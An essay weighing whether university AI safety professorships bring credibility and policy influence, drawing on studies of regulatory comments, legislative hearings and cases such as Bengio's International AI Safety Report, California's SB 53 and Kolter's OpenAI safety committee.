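# Academic credibility as a return on university AI safety posts

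## What a university safety post can return besides papers

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It covers technical research and policy, and people work on it in companies, non-profit institutes, government bodies and universities. The university work depends on safety faculty, meaning tenured or tenure-track professors whose main subject is AI safety. Funders considering whether to pay for such a post, and researchers considering whether to take one, usually ask what papers it will produce.

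A post also affects how seriously people take what its holder says. A minister's adviser may return a professor's call but ignore an unknown researcher with the same views. Academic credibility is the extra belief or attention a person's claims get because of their university post and scholarly record. Among a post's non-research returns (its benefits other than research output), credibility is the most likely to be large.

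### The terms of the job

In North America a new professor usually starts on the tenure track, a probation of around six years, after which the university judges the professor's record with letters from outside experts. Professors who pass get tenure, a permanent appointment that the university can end only for narrow reasons such as serious misconduct, and those who don't normally have to leave. During the probation, the professor also teaches, sits on committees and applies for grants, the competitive awards from public agencies and foundations that pay for students and equipment. The record consists largely of papers that have passed peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other researchers to read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, conferences count for more than journals, and most authors also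 post a preprint, a public version of the paper released before review.

Austin Henley, who has worked in universities, start-ups and large technology companies, remembers the tenure track as giving him supreme freedom over when, where and on what he worked, as long as he met requirements for funding, publications, service and teaching. Jack Baker, a professor at an American research university, takes it as common knowledge that these jobs are competitive and that the pressure to publish and win funding is high. Someone who wants to speak in public about AI risk can choose their subject from the start of the job but is not protected from dismissal until they get tenure.

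### Timelines and the pull of companies

The path to a faculty post includes a doctorate and often a temporary research position, so a student who starts today may be a decade or more from tenure. Whether that path is worth taking depends partly on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will transform society or match people at most work.

These estimates vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI meant a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert's middle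 date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a middle date of 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts a nearer milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months.

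*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group of forecasters it covered had shortened its estimates, and that none of the forecasts was especially reliable. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both predicted slower progress than occurred. That is some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. By November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, was reporting on experts who thought superintelligent AI was possible in 2027.

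Many safety researchers go to companies or non-profits instead of universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 news feature in Transformer, gives several of their reasons. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which computer science departments cannot support. Companies keep their best models closed, so researchers tend to think that relevant work requires a company job, although some company staff told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Publication is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in the rest of the world. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*,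 Rowan Zellers says he turned down every academic offer because OpenAI was the best place for his work and San Francisco was an amazing city to live in.

Working at a company has drawbacks too. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an enormous review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and said that it influenced which projects people took on. Non-profits escape that pressure, but most depend on donations from people with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among its chief concerns. Transformer argues that the field gave up academia's inherited legitimacy when it built its own institutions. Transformer's main funder is one of those donors, so the criticism at least runs against Transformer's own interest. But the evidence for that legitimacy is thin, because it comes from a Pew Research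 Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, which doesn't show that they trust academics more than company scientists.

### Separating the returns

Arguments about academic careers tend to lump several benefits together. Besides papers, academics produce trained students. David Krueger, then a new professor at Cambridge, guessed in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. Students add to research capacity indirectly, but a professor could train dozens of them without anyone outside the lab believing the professor's claims about AI risk.

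How much credibility a university post brings depends on the audience. Policymakers seldom have the training to check a technical claim about AI, so they rely on signs of competence and independence, and a university chair looks like both. Peer reviewers can check the claim, at least in principle. The post might still influence them through the professor's name on the paper, or it might help only because the professor has learned how to write for reviewers. Most machine learning researchers don't work on safety, but they decide whether it counts as a serious subject when they read or skip safety papers and when they encourage students to take it up or warn them off.

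A funder should want to buy counterfactual influence rather than belief, meaning a change in a decision that would not have happened without the person or post in question. A professor can have plenty of credibility but no counterfactual influence if committees listen politely and then make the decisions they would have made anyway.

A book can lend credibility to AI safety because of who wrote it, apart from what it says. In 2019 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the leading textbook on AI, published *Human Compatible*, on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the book as important partly because it showed that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about, whatever the chapters contained. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had filled that role before, but the reviewer thought Russell's book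 filled it better, in part because Bostrom was a philosopher. Both men were professors, so if the reviewer is right, a professorship is not enough without standing in the field whose opinion is at stake.

Some academics would put the non-research return first on principle. David Bau (2025), a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that companies provide customers with value, while academia creates purpose in the minds of students and in society. This ideal is attractive, but a funder cannot measure it. A funder also cannot treat credibility as a return independent of papers, because it comes from a scholarly record made up of papers.

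### Krueger's case for the university

In a 2021 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish, Krueger explained why he had taken the job at Cambridge. Many people worried about "x-risk" (existential risk, here the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably final) thought companies were a better place to work. He agreed that companies have more resources and give their staff fewer duties besides research. He also agreed that they will probably build the most powerful systems, so people who work there may be able to influence how those systems are built. He acknowledged that his choice was partly a matter of taste, since he did not much like coding, enjoyed managing people and giving talks, and did not want a boss.

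The part that bears on credibility is his claim that a university makes the better "bully pulpit", a prominent position from which to press a cause. Two of his grounds concern the listener. A tenure-track post at a top-20 institution has higher status than a research scientist's job at a company, and many academics regard employees of big technology companies with suspicion, as sell-outs or shills. His other grounds concern what the speaker is free to say:

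- Companies do not support many forms of outspoken advocacy.
- They are unlikely to support governance efforts that threaten their core business, and Krueger thought radical governance measures likely necessary, along with political alliances with critics of big tech.
- None of them had made a commitment to reducing x-risk that he found credible enough.
- Tenure protects a job much better than a company contract does.

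I̶t̶

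## How much weight policymakers give to university experts

Krueger expected people to take a professor's word more seriously than a company scientist's. Whether policymakers do so depends partly on how the advice reaches them, since some routes into government are by invitation only and others are open to anyone.

### Routes into government

Committee members and their staff choose the witnesses for a legislative hearing, and a professorship gives them an easy reason to invite someone the public has never heard of. A professorship helps in much the same way with advisory bodies, because the minister or agency that appoints the members may have to defend its choices. If a university post has an effect of its own, it should be largest when witnesses and advisers are chosen.

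Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency generally has to publish a draft rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. Professors get no extra access through this process, though an official might read a submission from a university more carefully.

Legislators and their staff also get a lot of advice in ordinary meetings. Missouri's legislature has an average of 2.2 staff per legislator, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2022), and they are usually too busy with constituents' queries and other duties to do much policy research, so a good briefing can matter a great deal. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested the effect of briefings with field experiments. As he told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he worked for a caucus (a group of legislators with a shared interest) in a southern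 state, prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, who were randomly assigned the bills they heard about. The briefings changed the behaviour of the legislators he met and their office mates. Zelizer was a doctoral student and got his meetings through the caucus, so a clear explanation from someone with access can work without a professor's title.

Governments also bring in outside experts through secondments and fellowships. A research project at Rutgers (2024) is based on the idea that the people most influential in bringing research to policymakers may already work inside government, because they have established relationships and see policymakers routinely. A university post could help someone win such a placement. Once the person is there, colleagues can judge their work directly and rely less on the title.

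### Evidence in public comments

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence in public comments on AI to US regulators. They searched the Federal Register and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information, and each of the 40 had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets drew 13,698 comments in total. The team removed 10,452 that were under two pages, then took out duplicates from mass campaigns and files with little readable text, which left 2,664.

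A language model extracted the citations from each comment. The researchers checked it against 101 comments they marked up by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of real citations it found with the share of its finds that were real. That should be accurate enough to compare groups, provided the errors don't fall mostly on one of them.

The table shows how many citations each type of commenter supplied, as a multiple of the number in a business comment of the same length.

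| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and cited research articles 83 per cent less often than websites. Universities cited more sources than businesses mainly because they cited more research. But civil society organisations cited about as many sources in total as universities, and more than three times as much research as businesses. An organisation outside the universities can therefore get much of the way to an academic style of comment by reading and citing more papers.

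Research can reach a regulator before it has been peer-reviewed. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9 per cent were to papers that were preprints on the day of the comment. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in their reliance on preprints, after allowing for comment length and differences between individual organisations. Of the 921 different preprints in the sample, 43.5 per cent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the newer ones may still do so.

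About 40 per cent of the research that university commenters cited came from their own institutions, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. Most of the universities' own work had passed peer review, while 64 per cent of the businesses' own work was in preprints. Tran and colleagues offer these differences only as a lead for further study. They fit the idea that university commenters bring peer-reviewed research as well as an academic title, but they also mean that much of the evidence universities cite comes from their own research.

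None of this shows that regulators changed their minds. Tran and colleagues had no measure of influence, partly because many of the dockets have not produced a regulation to compare with the comments. The earlier research they review is mixed. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which ought to favour universities. Other studies found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

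An agency may also cite a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record they can defend in court. An agency could therefore discuss a professor's comment at length in a final rule even if the comment had no influence on the rule.

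### Who testified to the Senate, and whose ideas prevailed

Academics have made up a sizeable share of the witnesses at Senate hearings on AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. The paper's full witness list is more balanced. Of the 21 witnesses, Leach classes eight purely as technology industry and seven as academic, but also labels three of those seven as having present or past industry ties.

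Leach read the testimony for recurring ideas and found three that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable, so there is little point in trying to stop it.
- American companies are building AI that upholds American values, and heavy regulation would put that at risk.

Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped AI would one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

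Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell, who both testified at the second hearing, had signed a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. At the hearing, Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause, but said he didn't think it would happen and compared the race to build AI to a gold rush. He listened to the professors but did not change his position on a pause.

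Leach's evidence shows which ideas prevailed better than it shows why. The paper presents representative quotations but does not count how often each idea came up or record who raised it first. For example, Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from that testimony. Senators may already have held these views before the hearings. Some of the ideas also weren't unique to industry, since Russell himself told the subcommittee that the technology could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

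Evidence from two hearings in Colorado looks more favourable to academics. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) compares a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI with a 2022 bill on facial recognition. No academics testified on the insurance bill, which passed on a party-line vote. Six testified on facial recognition, making them the largest group of witnesses. All six supported the restrictions, and the bill won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had.

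Jacobson and colleagues think that academics can help a bill gain support from both parties. That is plausible, but the two bills faced very different opposition. Ten insurance associations either opposed the first bill or asked for radical changes to it. Only two witnesses opposed the second, and a representative of the state's police chiefs backed a pause in buying the technology until there were rules for using it. We can't tell from only two cases how much the professors added.

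### Stories and expert information by email

Legislators' attention is easier to study by experiment than their votes. In late 2021, for *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. The emails went to essentially every state legislator in the United States and included an invitation to a webinar that December.

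Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email combined one of three kinds of content with one of two themes. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, basic background on the think tank. The theme was either economic and technological competition or AI's ethical and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China.

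Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. They conclude that the two worked equally well. The two themes also did equally well. Offices responded more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy. The researchers write in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that they were surprised stories did as well as expert information, given how much importance people in AI policy attach to technical expertise.

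In this experiment, "expert information" meant neutral facts about AI, not a message from someone with credentials. All six emails came from the same think tank, so the results can't show whether a professor's name would have raised or lowered the response. Testing this would require sending identical text under different signatures, such as those of a professor, a company scientist and a non-profit researcher, and randomly assigning recipients to each one.

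Engagement also doesn't imply agreement. A staff member who clicks on a fact sheet may not read it, and the legislator may never see it. The percentages are increases relative to the control group, so they don't mean that a third of offices responded.

Information about the sender can matter, though. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to lawmakers. In the first two, a personal story from the sender increased clicks. Anyone can tell a personal story, not just a professor, and the finding gives little reason to expect a list of academic qualifications to work as well.

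Expertise nonetheless matters to AI policy. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, studied federal policy documents, media coverage and messages from policymakers and the public, and concluded that experts still mainly drove the US agenda and the public played little part. But companies and think tanks also employ experts, so universities account for only some of that influence.

### The House committee's letter about AI safety research

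The most direct official criticism of AI safety's academic standards came on 14 December 2023, when members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The letter was about the AI Safety Institute that NIST was setting up, which would fund research by outside organisations. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, led the group.

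In extracts published by Rep. Foushee's office (2023), the members wrote that the state of AI safety research "creates challenges for NIST". They called findings within the community "often self-referential" and complained that they "lack the quality that comes from revision in response to critiques" from experts in the subject. They also objected that researchers in the field disagreed significantly about its scope, taxonomies and definitions. They asked NIST to award its funds transparently, to promote scientific and methodological quality among its research partners, and to brief them on the process and the use of the money.

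These legislators served on the committee that oversees NIST, and they treated a lack of peer review as a reason to be careful with public money. This is good evidence that a field with weak academic standards can lose some standing with policymakers.

The letter is weaker evidence for the value of a university post, because the members objected to how researchers checked their findings rather than to who employed them. A non-profit could answer that complaint by publishing in good journals and responding to its reviewers, while a professor who only posts preprints would still be open to it. The members asked for transparency and a briefing, but not for NIST to exclude anyone. The letter on its own doesn't show that any safety researcher lost a grant or a place at a meeting.

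This letter is in some tension with the public comments, where preprints made up over 40 per cent of the research cited. One explanation is that anyone can submit a preprint to a regulator, who is free to ignore it, whereas a grant commits public money to a researcher. If so, peer review should matter more to researchers who want government funding than to those who only want the government to consider their work.

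### Whom legislators say they trust

Between late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and asked them to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each on AI. The groups were academics, civil society and advocacy groups, the public, private companies, international bodies, the federal government and the media. In both parties, academics ranked second on average on ethical and social issues and third on security and economic competition.

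That is a high ranking, but only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took part, and people who answer an academic survey on AI may think unusually well of academics. The survey also put "academic researchers and think tanks" in one category, so a funder can't use the ranking to compare a professor with someone at a policy institute who has no university post, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between them.

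Surveys on health policy give more detail about what makes a source trustworthy, though their findings may not apply to AI. One of them, *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials to the research*, grouped state legislators by what they wanted from research. About 30 per cent gave little priority to any of the listed qualities, and even in that group the most popular was freedom from bias, at 37 per cent. In a much smaller group, who cared most about their constituents, 64 per cent gave high priority to research delivered by someone they knew or trusted.

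A university post can help a researcher be seen as objective, because a professor usually has no product to sell and no members to represent. It doesn't help much with building relationships, which takes time and repeated contact. In *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use of State Legislators*, a study of cancer policy from 2012 and 2013, legislators emphasised relationships when they judged sources, while advocates cared more about objectivity. Both groups seldom asked researchers or experts for advice.

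Some legislators rely little on universities for research. *Audience segmentation to disseminate behavioral health evidence to legislators* identified a group preoccupied with budgets, of whom only 18.3 per cent named universities as a primary source of behavioural health research. This share was significantly lower than in the study's other two groups.

Other policymakers would like to hear from professors more often. One interviewee in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research* said it would be great if academics got in touch more. Interviewees also supported policy fellowships and advisory boards that bring legislators and university experts together, and thought closer links would reduce their reliance on lobbyists. A professor's post and relationships with policymakers could reinforce each other if the professor contacts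 them regularly.

AI now also competes with human experts for influence on policymakers. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27 per cent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that this puts AI level with experts and web searches. A professor's papers may still reach policymakers through a chatbot's answer, but they may not notice who wrote them.

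### The post or the content

None of these studies isolates the effect of a university post, so any estimate of how much the post itself contributes is a judgement. It probably helps most before policymakers have heard the adviser's argument, when a committee is choosing witnesses or a staff member is deciding whose call to return. After that, the content of the advice and the adviser's relationships seem to matter more. Policymakers also appear to value things that tend to come with a post, especially independence and peer-reviewed work, but people can acquire these without becoming professors.

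The 2023 executive order on AI shows how much influence an organisation outside the universities can have on policy. A letter to Jason Matheny, head of the non-profit research organisation RAND, posted on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), complained that RAND had played an outsized part in drafting the order. According to the letter, Matheny had said days before the president signed the order that RAND was helping the White House. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that it went further. Even on the spokesperson's account, RAND advised on the text of a presidential order while it could still be changed, which is more influence than most professors gain by testifying at a hearing.

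## Cases in which professors shaped AI policy

Since 2023, professors have led an international assessment of AI risk, written the advice behind a California law, started a widely signed warning about extinction and chaired a company's safety committee. Someone else could have filled most of these roles, so the professors' counterfactual influence is smaller than it appears.

### Yoshua Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

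By 2023 Bengio was among the most respected computer scientists. He was a full professor at the University of Montreal and had founded Mila, a large AI institute in the city. He had also shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new UK government research unit, announced in its first progress report that he had joined its advisory board.

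Two months later the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union backed an independent report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI systems. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the independent report. Other leading academics would support him, the participating countries would send advisers, and the UK would provide the secretariat. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

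Bengio first brought the advisory panel together in early 2024. His team published an interim report that May for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025 for one in Paris. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) credits that edition to 100 experts. Two shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) followed, the second in November 2025. Another full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to the panel, and that the writers had full discretion over the content.

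The report makes no recommendations, so it is hard to trace any particular decision to it, but officials and their advisers do use it. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* presents its findings, and the experts who advised California in 2025 borrowed its definition of artificial general intelligence. These uses suggest that people treat the report as a standard reference, but they don't show that it changed a decision.

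A report would almost certainly have been written without Bengio, because the governments at Bletchley had agreed to have one. A professor would probably still have led it. The UK government has stressed that academics wrote the report and that industry had no influence over its content, which would have been hard to say if a company scientist had led it.

The choice of professor could still have made a difference. LeCun had the same prize as Bengio and a chair at New York University, but he described AI safety as a field "currently rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reprinted that remark among endorsements of the UK's new institute. A report under LeCun might well have given less space to the possibility of people losing control of AI, although the panel and the other writers would have limited how much he could change.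 Bengio's counterfactual influence lies mostly in the report's emphasis, and perhaps in persuading so many governments and experts to keep taking part.

### Professors for and against SB 1047

California's debate over AI safety shows that academic credibility can help opponents of a safety measure as much as supporters. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. That August, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a letter supporting the bill.

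Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued against the bill in Fortune magazine the same month, saying it would damage American AI, and academic research in particular. Li had created ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the deep learning boom, and had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. The news site CalMatters reported that members of Congress and the Biden administration had sought her views.

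Former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she came out against California's SB 1047. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, opposition by Pelosi and other federal politicians from California hurt the bill's prospects. The state legislature passed it with broad support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Technology companies had also lobbied against the bill, so it is impossible to know how much Li's criticism influenced Newsom. But she gave politicians a reason to oppose it that did not come from a company, and the bill failed despite support from two Turing Award winners. A funder who pays for more credible academics in AI can't assume that they will all support the same laws. Safety faculty are more likely than other professors to favour regulation, but they also disagree about which rules would help.

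### The California expert group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise the state on the most advanced AI models. Chayes was the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, was running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024), published that December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised a draft in early 2025 and a final report by the summer.

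The group released the draft on schedule on 18 March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June, also on schedule. Nineteen of the 23 authors were at Stanford or Berkeley. Reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, so Li's group took advice from people who had disagreed with her. The report described its approach as "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

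Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he had asked for the report. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The group's influence is visible in the text of *California SB 53* (2025). In the law's opening findings, the California Legislature praises the group by name for recommending "sound principles", and several other findings repeat the report's principles almost word for word. The law's requirements also include versions of most of the report's main proposals, though often weaker ones.

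| Proposal in the report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish more about their models | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and all developers covered by the law must publish a report with each new model |
| Outside experts should evaluate the models | Large developers must describe their approach to outside evaluation, but don't have to pass an independent audit |
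| The law should protect whistleblowers | It protects employees who work on critical safety risks, but not contractors |
| Governments should collect reports of harm | Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Governments should update the thresholds for regulation | A state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year |

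Bommasani and colleagues listed third-party evaluations among the "key instruments to increase transparency". In its findings, the legislature used the same phrase for whistleblower protections and public information but left out third-party evaluations, which suggests that the professors' influence did not extend to outside evaluation.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. It also lists changes that legislators had made to satisfy opponents, which show that companies with something to lose could still get the bill changed, whatever the report recommended. Legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

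### Whether California needed the professors

Wiener would probably have introduced a bill anyway. He proposed SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the final report. An early version (California Legislature, 2025) did little more than declare an intention to create safeguards, which might include the group's findings. Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

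The group may have had more effect on the governor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his veto message, in which he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The group's report gave him such an analysis from experts he had chosen, so he could sign a bill that followed it without appearing to reverse himself. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as building on the report, and included a statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes that the law moved the state towards their principles.

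Newsom might have signed a bill this narrow without any report, and may have wanted the experts mainly to justify a compromise. The similar wording doesn't settle the question, because legislators who want a governor's signature have good reason to quote the governor's experts. The group probably made the law more likely to pass and focused it more on transparency. But if Li had declined, Newsom could have found another eminent professor at Stanford or Berkeley.

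Cuéllar's part is harder to credit to a university, since he was running a think tank and had been a judge. He had also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, so one of the group's three leaders had publicly taken the worst AI risks seriously before Newsom appointed him.

### David Krueger and the 2023 extinction statement

Krueger says that warning began with him. He had studied deep learning under Bengio in Montreal and started at Cambridge in 2021, so he was much less established than Bengio or Li. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction risk had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

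On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. TIME put the total at more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders.

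Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had initiated the statement. Matt O'Brien, who covered it for the Associated Press, described him only as an academic who helped push for it, and credited CAIS with organising it. Both accounts could be true if Krueger suggested the statement and CAIS did most of the organising. Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, had founded it after his doctorate and had no faculty post.

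The design of the statement may explain its success better than anyone's job title. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed the much longer open letter calling for a pause, but the leaders of OpenAI and Google had not. The new statement asked for no specific policy, so company executives risked little by signing it. Hendrycks told O'Brien that CAIS kept it short so that scientists who disagreed about which risks were most likely or which solutions were best could all support it.

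The 2023 CAIS statement on AI risk did depend on academic credibility, but mostly that of people other than Krueger. Readers noticed it because Hinton and Bengio had signed it, and few would have known Krueger's name. A similar statement would probably have appeared in 2023 without him, because ChatGPT had already made AI risk a public subject and CAIS had the staff to organise one. It might have come later, or been longer and attracted fewer signatures. Krueger's Cambridge post may have helped him approach other academics, though he could also have reached many of them through contacts from his years in Montreal.

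### Krueger at the UK AI Safety Institute

In September 2023 the government's Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Krueger would help plan its research before the Bletchley summit. It also recruited Yarin Gal as a research director, while he kept his post at Oxford. After the summit the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Hogarth, the institute's chairman, reported in February 2024 that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after "a brilliant six months" helping to set it up.

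CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that appointed David Krueger to his current chair, describes him in its profile as a former research director of the institute. The government's two reports do not give him that title. The February 2024 report names three research directors: Gal and Chris Summerfield, who were Oxford professors, and Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind.

The institute would have existed without Krueger, and its early work may not have looked very different. The Taskforce's first researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join the department in April 2023. When Hogarth arrived in June, Rajkumar was the department's only specialist in advanced AI. The Taskforce said he had "materially influenced" many of the UK's AI safety efforts. A doctoral student who arrived early enough could have at least as much influence as a professor.

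Krueger helped set up the institute, but this did not give him lasting control over its approach. *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview article by Mattila, quotes him calling many of the methods "silly" and "BS". He has since founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns for international limits on AI, and also has a faculty post at the University of Montreal.

### Zico Kolter's formal power at OpenAI

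Kolter's credentials helped him gain authority over a company's decisions, which is more than most government advisers have. On 28 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a safety and security committee of its board. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led the committee, and Altman was a member. On 8 August OpenAI (2024) announced that Kolter was joining the board and the committee. He directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, where he had worked for 12 years, and much of his research was on making AI systems safe and robust. Altman left the committee that year, and Kolter became its chair.

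In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to agree to a change in its corporate structure. They made Kolter's oversight a central part of the deal, as O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. California's agreement names only Kolter and the attorney general, and lets Kolter observe every board meeting of the for-profit company. His four-person committee can block the release of an OpenAI model it considers unsafe.

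Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The difference he made could therefore be large or close to zero. The threat of a delayed release might make staff more careful even if the committee never delays one, but outsiders can't check that either. Confidentiality also takes away part of what Krueger valued in a university job, since a professor on a company's board can't say everything they know about the company.

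The committee would have existed without Kolter, because OpenAI formed it before he joined. As a professor, he had technical expertise and a job outside the company, which made him an attractive choice for chair after critics had accused OpenAI of rushing its products. But OpenAI doesn't require its safety overseers to be professors. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation put Paul Christiano on the same committee, and his background was in companies, non-profits and government.

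### Influence without a faculty post

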